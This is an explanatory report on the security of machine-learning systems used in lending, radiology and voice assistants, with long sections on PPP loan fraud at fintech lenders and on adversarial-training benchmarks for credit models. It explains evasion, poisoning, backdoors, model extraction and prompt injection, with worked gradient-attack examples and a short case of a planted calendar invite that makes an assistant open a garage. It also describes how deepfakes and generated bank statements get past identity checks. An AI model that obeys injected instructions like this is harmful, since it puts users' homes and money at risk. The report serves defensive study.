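# Are AI decision systems in lending, medical imaging and voice assistants being secured as they spread?

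## What these systems decide, how widely they are used, and what securing them means

Machine-learning models are computer programs that learn rules from past examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Lenders use them to judge who will repay, hospitals use them to look for disease in scans, and phones and smart speakers use them to work out what someone has asked for. A model's answer can lead a bank to pay out money, move a patient up the queue or unlock a door, so some people have a reason to tamper with the model.

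Adversarial machine learning is the study of such tampering and the defences against it. The academic literature is large, but there is little evidence about systems in everyday use. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) responds to that gap with a survey of 139 people who work with such models in industry.

An AI model is rarely used on its own. *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), defines an AI system as an information system with AI models among its components. The term "decision system" similarly covers the input, the model, the decision, and the people and checks around the model, any of which an attacker can target.

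### How an input becomes a decision

A loan applicant fills in an online form with a name, address, income, employer and the sum wanted. The lender's software adds a credit record from a bureau and sometimes a data feed from the applicant's bank account. Upstart, a US platform that arranges loans for banks, credit unions and investors, uses AI models to check applications as well as for the credit decision. Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), an amended quarterly filing with the US securities regulator, lists income and identity verification, fraud detection and the detection of loan stacking, in which a borrower takes out several loans before any of them shows up on the credit record.

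After the checks, a credit model estimates the probability that the applicant will default. The lender applies a cut-off rule to the estimate and either refuses the loan or offers an interest rate that rises with the risk. If the applicant accepts, the lender sends the money. Months later, the lender knows whether the borrower has repaid and can add that outcome to the data for training the next version of the model.

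A medical scan goes through more steps. The scanner collects raw measurements, and software turns them into images in a standard file format. The images travel over the hospital network to a digital archive, where radiologists can open them. A routing program sends a copy to the model, which may run on a hospital or vendor server. The model returns a mark on the image, a measurement, or a flag that moves the scan up the reading list. A radiologist then reads the scan alongside the model's output and signs a report, which the treating doctor acts on. In some products the model runs earlier in this process. Innolitics, a consultancy, counted 86 AI devices that US regulators authorised in the second quarter of 2026, of which 63 were stand-alone software and 23 were scanners, sensors and similar hardware with a model inside.

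Of these systems, voice assistants have the shortest path from input to action. A small program on the device listens for a wake word. Once it detects one, the device records what follows, and a speech-recognition model, often on the maker's servers, turns the sound into text. Software then works out what the text asks for. Older assistants picked from a fixed list of commands and filled in the details, so "wake me at seven" became the command to set an alarm for 07:00. Newer assistants pass the text to a large language model, a model trained on large amounts of text, which chooses among the tools available to it and can carry out several steps in a row. The device or a connected service then acts, for example by playing a song, sending a message or switching off the heating, and for most requests nobody approves the action first.

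The change to language models also widened the range of input. An assistant that can summarise email or read out a calendar takes in text from strangers, which enters the model along with the user's request. Kiribuchi and colleagues' general picture of an AI system includes these connections, both to outside sources of information and, through plug-ins, to other systems.

### How far each has spread

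Upstart reports that 91% of the loans on its lending platform in the first half of 2026 went through with no human intervention on its part. Quartr's *Upstart (UPST) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) puts new loans at $4.2 billion for the second quarter, 50% more than a year earlier.

The 91% is a share of loans, not applications, so it leaves out everyone the models turned away. The words "by Upstart" also leave open what a partner bank's staff may have done. The share varies widely between products. In its *UPST Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Upstart put the fully automated share of its home loans at just over a quarter. Upstart sells automation, so a traditional bank probably automates a much smaller share of its loans, and one company's filing cannot give the share for lending as a whole. The filing does show that a business can arrange billions of dollars of credit a quarter with none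 of its own staff looking at most of the loans.

The best public source on AI in medical imaging is the list of devices that use AI kept by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale. The FDA updated the list on 4 September 2026, according to *CDRH New* (2026), the news log of its device centre. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, counts 1,614 devices on the updated list. Of these, 1,230 (76%) are in radiology and 154 are in cardiovascular medicine, the second-largest category.

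Most of this growth is recent. The FDA authorised 6 such devices in 2015, 114 in 2020 and 335 in 2025, according to Mesko's yearly counts. Another 181 are dated 2026, the latest 29 June, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The totals for past years rise slowly because the agency adds devices to the list retroactively.

Pouyan Golshani, a radiologist, attributes radiology's large share of the list to what the field already had. In GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), a press release from the company he founded, he cites digital images, common file standards and systems for moving scans to the person who reads them. His explanation is plausible, but the peer-reviewed study he led, which covered 1,430 records from the list, did not test it. A common format and a predictable route also help an intruder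 as much as a developer. The same study found that 502 of the 740 companies on the list have a single authorised device. If those companies also have small staffs, much of the security work falls to firms with few people to do it.

An authorisation permits a maker to sell a device, but it does not show that any hospital has bought it or that any radiologist looks at its output. GigHz states that the study measures neither clinical adoption nor benefit to patients. Most devices, 1,553 of the 1,614 in Mesko's count, came through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* describes a *PLOS Digital Health* study of the clinical evidence behind 1,357 cleared devices. The researchers could link 34 of them to a registered prospective trial,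 meaning one that follows patients forward from the start, and found 3 for which anyone had evaluated outcomes such as death or readmission.

IntuitionLabs cites trade reporting from mid-2024 that the US public health insurance agency had assigned payment for only about ten AI devices. That figure is old, and hospitals can buy software that no insurer pays for separately, but it is still a reason not to treat 1,614 as a measure of daily use.

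The list can also undercount AI in health care. The FDA finds entries largely by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, so devices whose summaries have not yet appeared must wait for a later update, according to the FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*. Software outside device regulation never appears on the list. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) notes that the agency regulates only a subset of the AI in health care, where hospitals and insurers also use such software for financial and administrative work.

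Voice assistants are the hardest of the three to count. Their makers do not need marketing authorisation of the kind the FDA grants, so there is no comparable register. Sales figures come from the companies themselves and do not show how many of the devices sold are in use. The shift towards language models is clearer. In 2025 Amazon began to roll out Alexa+, a version of its assistant that relies on language models, and Google started to move its household devices from Google Assistant to Gemini, its language model. Many homes therefore have devices that were installed for timers and music and have since gained much wider abilities through a software update.

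These differences affect how much damage a wrong output can do. Most of Upstart's loans are paid out without anyone at the company reviewing the model's decision. A radiologist normally reads a scan before making a diagnosis, though a scan the model has ranked low may wait longer to be read. With a voice assistant, the only check is often the user, who has to be within earshot and notice the error.

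### Five ways to attack a model

Evasion means changing an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output. Write f for the model, x for an ordinary input and y for the right answer, and suppose the model gets this input right, so that f(x) = y. The attacker looks for a small change d such that

f(x + d) ≠ y

while y remains the right answer for the altered input. The condition on y carries much of the meaning. If an attacker paints a tumour out of a scan completely, the model that reports no tumour has described the picture correctly, and the fault lies in the picture. In evasion proper a competent person would still give the old answer. The altered input x + d is an adversarial example. Sometimes the attacker will settle for any error, and sometimes only a particular wrong answer will do, such as "no disease" for a scan that shows cancer.

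A change to an input usually counts as small if no part of the input moves by more than a set limit, ε. A simple model shows why small changes can be enough. Suppose a model multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight, adds up the results, and reports disease when the total is above zero. A slice from a CT scanner commonly has 512 × 512 pixels, or 262,144. Let the weights have an average size of 0.001, and let the attacker move each pixel by ε = 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, always in the direction that lowers the total. Each pixel then changes the total by only about 0.00001. Together they lower it by ε times the sum of the sizes of the weights, or about 2.6, so a scan with a confident disease score of 2 drops to about −0.6 and is reported as healthy. Real diagnostic models are more complicated than a weighted sum, but an attacker can compute the most damaging direction for them in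 much the same way and take several small steps along it.

The idea fits loan applications less well. A loan form has a few dozen fields, while an image has hundreds of thousands of pixels. A changed field may be a lie, or it may reflect a real change in the applicant's circumstances that should change the decision.

Poisoning takes place earlier, in the training data. The attacker changes the examples, their labels or both so that the model learns what the attacker wants. For example, a fraud ring could take out many small loans under profiles of a certain type and repay every one. A lender that trains its next model on those repayments may come to treat that type as safe, and the ring could then take out large loans and leave them unpaid. This attack is possible because the lender retrains on data from daily operation, a practice that Kiribuchi and colleagues assume in their general picture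 of an AI system. One variant, the backdoor, makes the model fail only on inputs that carry a mark the attacker has chosen, so a test on ordinary inputs would miss it.

Model extraction means copying a model by using its answers. To copy a lender's scoring rule, someone could send many invented profiles to its online rate checker, record each offer, and train a second model to reproduce them. Grosse and colleagues call this model stealing and class it as harm to the owner's intellectual property. The thief can also use the copy to prepare another attack, testing it as often as necessary without the lender seeing.

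Membership inference uses a model's outputs to find out whether a particular record was in its training data. Models tend to be somewhat more confident about examples they were trained on, and the attacker looks for that difference. For most data, the finding would matter little. But if a hospital trained a model only on scans of patients with a certain cancer, an attacker who learns that a person's scan was in the training data also learns that person's diagnosis.

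Prompt injection is specific to systems that contain a language model. The attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads or hears, and the model follows them as though the user had given them. For example, a stranger might send a calendar invitation whose description tells a voice assistant to open the garage. When the owner asks what is on for tomorrow, the assistant reads the invitation and opens the door. Such systems are vulnerable by design because the user's request and the outside text reach the model as one stream of words, with no dependable boundary between them. Prompt injection is a fairly new addition to published lists of attacks. Grosse and colleagues did not include it in their 2022 definitions, but Kiribuchi and colleagues listed it as one of eleven main types in 2025. Their other types include hiding malicious code in model files and energy-latency attacks,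 which feed a model inputs that make it use unusual amounts of time and power.

When Grosse and colleagues reviewed defences for AI systems, they described the trade-offs in poisoning defences as comparatively well understood and most evasion defences as caught in an arms race with new attacks. They found proposed defences against model stealing but no agreed standard. The best-known defence against evasion is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and gives it the correct label for each attacked input. The model learns to resist similar attacks, but this does not reliably protect it against different ones.

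### What the attacker can see

The difficulty of all these attacks depends on the attacker's access to the model. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's internals, including its weights, and can directly calculate the best direction for the change d, as in the CT slice example. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see the outputs, and so has to work by trial and error. If the model returns a score, the attacker can see whether each change helped, but a bare "approved" or "refused" gives much less information. The attacker can also train a substitute model, use full knowledge of it to find an altered input that fools it, and try that input on the original. This often works, because models that learn the same task tend to make related mistakes.

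Attackers have very different access to systems in the three sectors. Anyone can buy a smart speaker and experiment on it at home, unobserved, for months. An attacker can query a lender's model over the internet, but each query is an application, and many unusual ones may attract attention. A diagnostic model usually runs inside a hospital's network, so an outsider needs a way in, a copy of the product or an accomplice. A laboratory result obtained with white-box access is weak evidence about any of these situations until somebody repeats it under the conditions a real attacker would face.

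### Attack, error and ordinary break-in

Grosse and colleagues call a failure a security failure if somebody induced it and a safety failure if the system went wrong on its own. The practitioners they surveyed often conflated the two. Kiribuchi and colleagues instead use "AI safety" as the broad term for safe, reliable and ethical operation, and "AI security" for the part of it that deals with malicious acts. The first distinction is more useful for judging evidence, because tests for one kind of failure can completely miss the other.

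A developer who reports 95% accuracy has tested the model on a sample of ordinary inputs and counted how often it was right. An attacker can choose how to alter an input, and for any given scan needs only one change within the permitted limit that causes an error. Robust accuracy therefore counts an input only if the model gets it right under every change within that limit. A model can score very well on ordinary accuracy and close to zero on robust accuracy.

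Regulators can address a device's safety without addressing its security. In April 2026 the FDA refused a request to exempt some radiology software from review before sale, and the FDA log shows a further notice about exempting such devices on 16 September 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* lists the agency's reasons for the refusal as variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale. All three would apply even if nobody attacked the software. A device can satisfy the agency on each of them and still fail when someone deliberately changes an image's brightness by one per cent.

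Securing the model also differs from securing networks and accounts. An intruder who steals a password to the image archive can swap one patient's scan for another's, and adversarial training will not help, since the model will read the wrong scan correctly. Firewalls do not stop a fraudulent loan application or a sound played to attack a voice assistant, because these systems have to accept applications and sounds. Grosse and colleagues found that practitioners worried more about ordinary threats, such as weak access control and the theft of computing resources, than about attacks on the model. The practitioners may well be right, since several attacks on models require an ordinary break-in first, and an intruder who is already inside often has simpler ways to do damage.

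### Four questions for every case

News of an attack on an AI system can refer to anything from a calculation on a research computer to a theft. Four questions sort such reports:

1. Has anyone demonstrated the attack?
2. Did it work on a product in use?
3. Has anyone used it for gain or to do harm?
4. What protection exists, and who has tested it?

A demonstrated attack is one that researchers have shown to work under stated conditions. Those conditions often include help that a criminal would lack, such as the model's weights or a quiet room. One success is enough to refute a claim that the system cannot fail in that way. It doesn't show how often the attack happens or whether it would be worth anyone's effort, so the question about products in use is separate.

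A recorded attack, one documented as the work of a person seeking gain or harm, shows that the attack was worth the trouble to at least one person, even if a researcher would find the method crude. Other attacks can go unrecorded because a successful evasion looks like an ordinary mistake. The lender sees a borrower who stopped paying, and the hospital sees a missed finding. A short list of recorded attacks can therefore mean that few took place or that few came to light, and Grosse and colleagues' respondents did report some evasion and poisoning that had never reached the press. A record may also misattribute the cause, since a loan fraud that passed through an automated lender need not have involved any weakness in the model. For example, the fraud may have relied on a stolen identity that would have fooled a clerk too.

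Testing a defence provides evidence only about the attacks the tester tried. A filter that stops every known adversarial example may fail against someone who studies it and designs around it, so a serious test includes attackers who know how the defence works. It also matters who runs the test. A maker that checks its own product chooses the attacks, the settings and the results it publishes, while an outside team with no stake in the outcome is more likely to continue until something breaks. Even a good result can become outdated, because developers retrain models and connect them to new services, so the product in use may no longer be the one that passed.

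## Invented borrowers: fraud against automated loan approval

In 2020 and 2021 the US government put nearly $800 billion into the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP), which offered loans to help small businesses keep their staff during the pandemic. Private lenders took the applications and paid out the money, some relying heavily on software. Fraudsters applied with invented companies, stolen names and forged tax forms, and many got loans. The program is unusually well documented because the government published data on millions of individual loans and a congressional inquiry obtained the lenders' internal messages.

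### What the lenders checked

Businesses with fewer than 500 employees could borrow up to $10 million, and self-employed people could borrow too. The government would forgive the loan if the borrower spent it on wages and certain other costs. Borrowers could get two and a half months' payroll, counting at most $100,000 a year for each person. A business with one worker could therefore borrow no more than $20,833, a figure that recurs throughout the fraud cases.

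Lenders did not have to judge whether a borrower would repay. According to *We Are Not the Fraud Police* (2022), a staff report of the US House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, they had four duties. They had to confirm that they had received the borrower's signed statements and information showing that the business was paying staff around 15 February 2020, and that its average monthly payroll was as claimed. They also had to follow the Bank Secrecy Act, the US law against money laundering, which requires lenders to verify their customers' identities.

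The PPP therefore tested the checks that come before the credit model in an ordinary loan, rather than the model itself. Those checks establish whether the applicant exists and whether the documents are real.

Much of the lending went through financial technology companies, or fintechs, which take applications online and use software for work that bank staff would otherwise do. Kabbage, an Atlanta fintech that handled more than 310,000 PPP loans, ran applications through automated screens and sent some to human reviewers. By July 2020 its executives knew that the system had approved falsified tax documents with no manual input. One fraud ring sent in forged W-3 forms, on which an employer totals the year's wages, and asked for the same amount in several applications. The forms passed every automated screen, and only the banks receiving the money noticed the fraud.

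The Select Subcommittee staff also reviewed Kabbage's files on several farms that did not exist. One was a nut farm with an address on a New Jersey sandbar. It had filed the wrong tax form, listed no wages and claimed a gross margin of 82%, compared with an average of about 14% for US farms. Kabbage lent it the full $20,833. A supposed strawberry farm's application was marked "Verified" even though a database search had failed to match the business name, address, tax number or phone.

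Bluevine, a fintech company in California, turned down one applicant over falsified bank statements in May 2020. A week later it approved a second false application for the same business, from the same internet address, for $841,000. The leader of a $20 million fraud scheme recommended Bluevine to an accomplice because "it's all automated", and said that four of the seven applications he made the night before had already gone through.

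### Why a lender had little reason to look

The Small Business Administration (SBA), the federal agency in charge, guaranteed the loans in full and promised not to hold lenders responsible for borrowers who turned out to be ineligible. It also paid lenders a fee, but only for loans they made. At first the fee was 5% on loans up to $350,000, or $1,042 on a loan of $20,833. After Congress changed the rules in December 2020, the fee on loans of $50,000 or less became half the loan or $2,500, whichever was lower, so a lender now earned $2,500 on the same loan.

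A little arithmetic shows what this does to the case for checking. Let p be the share of applications that are fraudulent, k the share of those that a check catches, L the size of the loan, s the part of a loss that falls on the lender, F the fee and c the cost of the check. The lender's average gain from checking one application is

p × k × (s × L − F) − c

Suppose one application in ten is fraudulent, a $20 check catches half of the fraudulent ones, and each loan is for $20,833 with a $2,500 fee. A lender with its own money at stake (s = 1) gains about $897 per application from the check. A lender with a full guarantee (s = 0) loses $145 per application by running it. These figures leave out lawsuits and damage to reputation, which came later and seriously harmed some companies.

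When an analyst at Kabbage asked about several applications that had come from a single device, a risk manager replied that "the risk here is not ours". Kabbage cut the teams mainly responsible for fraud review from 84 people in April 2020 to 42 by June. Blueacorn, a company founded to process PPP loans for other lenders, took more than $1 billion in fees and spent $8.6 million of that on preventing fraud.

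A weaker version of the same problem exists in ordinary lending wherever a platform earns a fee for arranging loans that investors hold. The investors can take their money elsewhere if too many borrowers disappear without repaying, so the platform has more reason to check applicants than a PPP lender had.

### False data, correct score

None of these frauds required any knowledge of a model's weights. An invented borrower is an entirely new input x with values any lender would accept, whereas evasion slightly alters an existing input. If a real business with the same payroll and accounts would deserve the loan, approval is the correct output for x, and the error is in the data. Real applicants who adjust their answers are a different case because the borrower exists.

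If an honest plumber and a fraudster submit loan forms with identical entries, the model must accept both or refuse both. Retraining cannot change this, because the model computes the same output from the same entries. To tell the two applicants apart, the lender needs information from outside the form, such as the tax office's payroll records.

Forged documents are a partial exception. Software that checks a tax form for tampering is a classifier too, and a forgery that passes it is a true evasion, since a careful examiner would still call the form a forgery. Kabbage's analysts complained that reviewers sent them odd-looking documents that the screening software had marked as clear. But a forger can still work by trial and error, submitting a document and waiting to see whether the money arrives. An official in the SBA inspector general's office told the Select Subcommittee that people on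 the dark web swapped tips and identified Bluevine, Blueacorn and Womply, another processing company, as the easiest targets.

### How many loans looked suspicious

The most thorough outside estimate comes from three finance researchers at the University of Texas. Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2021) released *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?* as a working paper soon after the scheme closed, and Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023) published the final version under the same title in the *Journal of Finance*. They started from the SBA's public data, which give each borrower's name, address, industry, loan amount and number of jobs, along with the lender. They then compared the loans with business registers, postal records, census counts of businesses and data from a second relief programme. Four main indicators marked a loan as suspicious:

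- The borrower claimed to be a registered company but did not appear properly in a state register.
- Several loans went to the same residential address.
- The loan implied unusually high pay per worker for the industry and area.
- The number of jobs differed sharply from the number the same business gave in the other programme.

The last indicator works because borrowers had reason to lie differently to the two schemes. In the other programme a higher headcount meant a larger advance, while in the PPP a sole worker on $100,000 could claim the maximum for one person without inventing a staff. In testimony to a House subcommittee, Griffin (2022) described many borrowers who had reported ten employees to one scheme and only themselves to the other. The team also looked for patterns across loans and found 938 in downtown Chicago for "miscellaneous crop farming", each for $20,000.

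Of about 11.5 million loans, 1.41 million, worth $64.2 billion, had at least one of the main indicators. *Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes*, published by the researchers' own university through its McCombs School of Business, gives the share as 12% for all lenders and 23% for fintechs. Fintechs made about 32% of the loans, so the rate for all other lenders works out to about 7%. The gap widened over time. Griffin and colleagues found that the level of suspicious lending by fintechs in 2021 was four times what it was at the start.

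Rates varied greatly among fintechs. The 12 lenders with the highest rates were all fintechs, and at ten large ones more than a quarter of loans had an indicator. Square and Intuit, also fintechs, had some of the lowest rates of any lender. Griffin concluded that online lending itself did not seem to be the problem. He pointed out that both companies already had many customers, and a lender that has dealt with a shop for years has much less need to check that it exists.

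The researchers themselves say that an indicator is not proof of fraud. *Using Metrics of Potential Misreporting to Assess the Extent of PPP Fraud* (2022), by Jeff Dominitz, an economist whose work Blueacorn paid for, argues that the indicators too often flag one-person businesses run from home, which were the fintechs' main customers. Of the loans that Blueacorn processed, 99.8% went to businesses reporting a single job, compared with about 35% at traditional lenders, and over 90% went to residential addresses, compared with 42%. The address indicator could flag two honest hairdressers working from the same house. Dominitz also objects that the study gives no way to tell how many flagged loans were honest or how many fraudulent loans went unflagged.

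The second objection is right, and the total began at 1.8 million loans, rose to 2.1 million and then fell as the researchers changed their data and methods. The first objection probably explains part of the gap between lenders but not all of it. Griffin reported that fintechs had higher rates within every type of borrower and after controlling for loan features. The register indicator doesn't apply to sole traders, since it covers only companies that have to register. Griffin has an interest too, as he runs a firm that investigates financial fraud. He told Congress that fintech loans were 6.52 times as likely "to be fraudulent", which is a stronger claim than indicators can support.

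Other totals vary widely. By October 2022 federal prosecutors had charged about 1,850 people with pandemic fraud and alleged actual losses of some $1.6 billion. Using looser indicators, Griffin put suspicious PPP lending at $117.3 billion. The SBA's inspector general later estimated more than $200 billion in fraudulent loans across the PPP and its companion programme, according to the McCombs School of Business. The prosecutors' figure covers only people they had charged, and the others are estimates, so the true loss is unknown.

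### How far the lenders' defence holds

The lenders blamed the SBA's rules for the fraud, as Kabbage's head of policy did in an internal email. A consulting firm that Kabbage hired in 2020 concluded that the company's programme met the limited requirements overall, but found that three of the ten approved applications it tested lacked a required document. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also mainly blames the government, arguing that a guarantee removes a lender's incentive to look closely at risk.

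Fintechs could also claim to have reached people whom banks had neglected. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Schwellenbach cited research finding that fintech lending was more common in areas with fewer bank branches, lower incomes and larger minority populations. Future Nexus, an industry outlet, cites a Federal Reserve finding that over 90% of large banks' PPP lending went to existing clients, compared with 30% for fintechs. A lender that lends to more new customers will get more applicants using false identities, however careful it is.

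This defence explains why fraud was high everywhere, but it explains less well why some lenders had much more fraud than others under the same rules. Celtic Bank, a federally regulated bank that lent both directly and through fintechs, estimated that 7% of its lending through Bluevine was fraudulent, compared with under 5% of its direct lending. Lenders also still had to verify identity. Kabbage's head of strategy told an employee that without definitive proof of fraud "we have to let it through", but the Select Subcommittee staff could find no basis for that in the rules. The subcommittee had a Democratic majority and its staff were quick to blame the Trump administration, but the emails they printed are damaging to the lenders however they are read.

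Kabbage's successor company agreed to a settlement of up to $120 million with the Justice Department. As the National Law Review explains, the company admitted to miscalculating borrowers' wages, which inflated their loans, and will owe up to $63.2 million for that. The rest resolves the Justice Department's unproven allegations that Kabbage knowingly set its fraud thresholds too low, relied on inadequate automated tools and discouraged reviewers from asking borrowers for evidence. Kabbage was bankrupt by then, so the amount the government receives depends on the bankruptcy, according to American Banker's *Kabbage, a bankrupt fintech lender, settles PPP fraud case with DOJ*. The government has since joined a lawsuit against former Kabbage executives, and the Justice Department's complaint (2024) seeks triple damages.

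### Synthetic identities, generated documents and deepfakes

PPP frauds were often crude. One man who claimed to employ 69 people at his Florida home gave Bluevine tax forms that showed identical figures for four quarters in a row, and got $1.9 million. Files for some fake businesses used headshots of Barbie and Ken dolls as identity photos, according to the McCombs School of Business. By 2026, anyone with access to generative AI could make more convincing fakes.

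A synthetic identity mixes real and invented details, for example a child's Social Security number with a made-up name and date of birth. The fraudster applies for a little credit under that name, which can lead a credit bureau to open a file. The fraudster then repays small debts on time for some months to look like a good borrower, before borrowing as much as possible and disappearing. A lender that checks the application against the bureau's file will find that they match, because the fraudster created both. The fraud may also go unreported, since a child does not check a credit record.

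Generated documents lack the signs that exposed the cruder fraud rings. A language model can write a year of bank transactions in which the balances add up, wages arrive on payday and no two applicants share a figure, and other software can lay them out like a real bank's statement. Many lenders also ask for a selfie or a short video to compare with the photo on an identity document. An attacker can respond with a deepfake, an image or video that software has made or altered to show a chosen face. The attacker can hold the deepfake up to the camera on another screen, or use software to feed it to the lender's app in place of the camera's picture.

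There is no independent count of how often these methods succeed against lenders. Griffin and colleagues could study the PPP from outside because the SBA published the loans. Private lenders publish nothing comparable, and may record a synthetic borrower's unpaid loan as an ordinary default. Companies that sell identity checks do publish figures, but they have a commercial interest in the results and usually count attempts they detected among their own customers.

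### What stops an invented borrower

The most direct remedy is to check the application against a source that the applicant does not control. After PPP loans had been paid out, the SBA flagged nearly 800,000 because the business did not seem to meet the requirement of existing before 15 February 2020, and nearly 240,000 because the business was inactive. A flag only means that a loan needs a closer look, but a search before payment would have raised the same questions. However, many sole traders are not in any company register, and a fraudster can register a company that does nothing. A data feed straight from the applicant's bank protects against forged statements, but not against accounts opened under a synthetic identity.

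Bluevine provides the best figures on tighter screening. Under pressure from Celtic Bank, it added new software and manual reviews in mid-2020, then tested the new checks on fraudulent applications it had already approved. The checks would have caught 78% of them. That figure is probably too high, because the test could include only frauds that had been discovered, and the fraudsters had no chance to adapt. Celtic estimated that the fraudulent share of money lent through Bluevine fell from 8.54% on first loans to 0.08% on second loans. Much of that drop may have other causes, since second loans went to borrowers who had already been through the process once, and some frauds had had less time to surface. The steep fall in the monthly count of frauds after the June changes is better evidence, although it comes from the companies involved.

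Sharing information between institutions helped when somebody acted on it. Receiving banks spotted the ring that used forged W-3 forms, and Wells Fargo, which processed Kabbage's transfers, warned of a jump in confirmed fraud. A fraud executive at Citibank wrote to Kabbage about a suspicious loan and offered to return what was left of it, but he got no reply and could not keep holding the money. Shared data could also reveal a group of applicants using the same device or address, even when each application looks fine alone. The follow-up study *Is Fraud Contagious?* (2024), by Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan, suggests that such links matter, because suspicious loans spread between socially connected areas whose residents often used the same fintechs.

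Human review stops very little fraud when reviewers lack the time or authority to do it properly. Kabbage's analysts reported odd documents and repeated devices, but managers told them to approve applications unless they had a convincing reason to refuse. Blueacorn used many human reviewers and told them that an application should take less than 30 seconds. Former reviewers said they had not been trained to spot a fake driving licence.

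Liveness tests try to confirm that a real person is in front of the camera, for example by asking the applicant to turn their head or by looking for the texture of a screen. They can stop a printed photo or a replayed video. They don't rule out a deepfake fed directly into the app, because there is no screen to detect and the software can turn the fake head on request. The lender therefore also has to check that the picture comes from a real camera. Even a perfect liveness test shows only that someone is there, so a fraudster with a synthetic identity can pass it by sitting for the photo in person.

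The SBA is still looking for fraud in loans that have already gone out. In July 2026 it made permanent a pilot that uses AI and software from Palantir, a data analysis company, to find leads for prosecutors and recover money, according to Goodwin's *SBA Analytics Initiative May Accelerate Pandemic-Era Relief Fraud Enforcement* (2026). Recovering money afterward is a poor substitute for checking earlier. The SBA had recovered $28 billion by the time of the McCombs School of Business account.

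## Real applicants who change their answers to get a better credit score

Real applicants can also mislead a lender. Someone who earns $48,000 may enter $60,000, or borrow from a relative to clear a credit card for the week when the lender checks it. Both are evasion, because they don't make the person more likely to repay. Paying off the card for good would make them a safer borrower, but the lender often cannot tell from the entries whether the applicant has done that or only cleared the balance temporarily.

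### How a gradient attack picks the change

The loss, written L, measures how far a model's output is from a given answer. Its gradient gives, for each input, how fast the loss would rise if that input went up a little. A defaulter who wants the model to answer "will repay" should move each entry in whichever direction lowers the loss for that answer:

x′ = x − ε · m · sign(∇L(f(x), repaid))

Here x is the honest application and x′ the altered one. The gradient ∇L is taken with respect to the entries in x, and the sign function keeps only the direction for each entry, up or down. The mask m is 1 for entries the applicant can change and 0 for the rest, and ε is the step size. Researchers call this one-step attack the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

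Suppose a lender computes a default score of 0.1 − 1.5 × income + 1.2 × card use, with both entries on a scale from 0 to 1, and refuses anyone who scores above zero. An applicant with an income of 0.3 and card use of 0.5 scores 0.25 and is refused. With ε = 0.1, the attack raises income to 0.4 and lowers card use to 0.4, so the score drops to −0.02 and the lender approves the loan. Because the attack has only two entries to alter, it has to change each one ten times as much as it changed a pixel in the CT example.

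Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps, recalculates the gradient after each one, and pulls back any entry that has moved by more than ε. DeepFool estimates the nearest point at which the decision flips and moves just past it, with no fixed ε. Salt-and-pepper noise sets randomly chosen entries to their highest or lowest values without using the gradient.

Adversarial training turns the same calculation into a defence. Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the examples as they are. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each example:

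min over θ of (1/N) Σ max over d in D of L(f(x + d), y)

D is the set of allowed changes, y is the correct answer, and the sum runs over the N training examples. Finding the true worst change is usually too slow, so developers approximate it with an attack such as PGD. The worst change also depends on the current weights, so a developer who follows the formula has to rerun the attack as training goes on.

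### The Lending Club benchmark

Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) report the fullest recent test on loan data in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*. They used 396,030 loans from Lending Club, a US company that matched borrowers with investors online, and trained three types of model: logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability; a neural network; and a transformer, the design behind language models, adapted to tables of data.

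The researchers let the attacks alter only what they thought an applicant could plausibly change: annual income, debt-to-income ratio, credit card balance, share of the card limit in use, loan purpose and zip code. They trained separate versions of each model on clean data, on data that included each of the four attacks, and on data that included a mixture of attacks. In the attacked training sets, 20% of the data was altered. They then tested every version on clean data and on each attack.

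The main measure was the AUC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen repaid loan as safer than a randomly chosen defaulted one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The table below shows the transformer's results. FGSM and PGD share a column because their scores were identical to three decimals.

| Training data | Clean test | FGSM or PGD test | DeepFool test | Salt-and-pepper test |
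|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| FGSM | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.894 | 0.858 |
| PGD | 0.902 | 0.976 | 0.911 | 0.861 |
| DeepFool | 0.903 | 0.894 | 0.907 | 0.864 |
| Salt-and-pepper | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| Mixed | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

Training on either FGSM or salt-and-pepper noise gave no protection against the other. Training on a mix of the two worked well in every test. The table supports Niewzwaag and colleagues' conclusion that a lender who tests a defence only against the attack it was trained on will overestimate its protection.

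### What the missed defaulters would cost

AUC is hard to translate into money, but the researchers also give the number of loans each model flagged as likely defaults and the share of those flags that were right. For logistic regression on clean data, 17,453 flags at 53.5% correct means about 9,340 defaulters caught. The test round had 62,599 loans, of which about 12,320 had ended in default. The same arithmetic for the attacked data, rounded to the nearest ten, gives:

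| Test data | Defaulters caught | Defaulters approved | Defaulters as a share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 9,340 | 2,980 | 6.6% |
| FGSM or PGD | 8,010 | 4,310 | 9.3% |
| DeepFool | 6,930 | 5,380 | 11.3% |
| Salt-and-pepper | 9,090 | 3,230 | 7.4% |

The average loan in the data was $14,114, and approvals on clean data came to about $640 million. If the lender loses half of each defaulted loan, the extra defaulters cost it about $9 million under FGSM and $17 million under DeepFool. A lender that keeps three cents of every dollar lent, after its other costs, would lose about half its profit to FGSM and nearly all of it to DeepFool.

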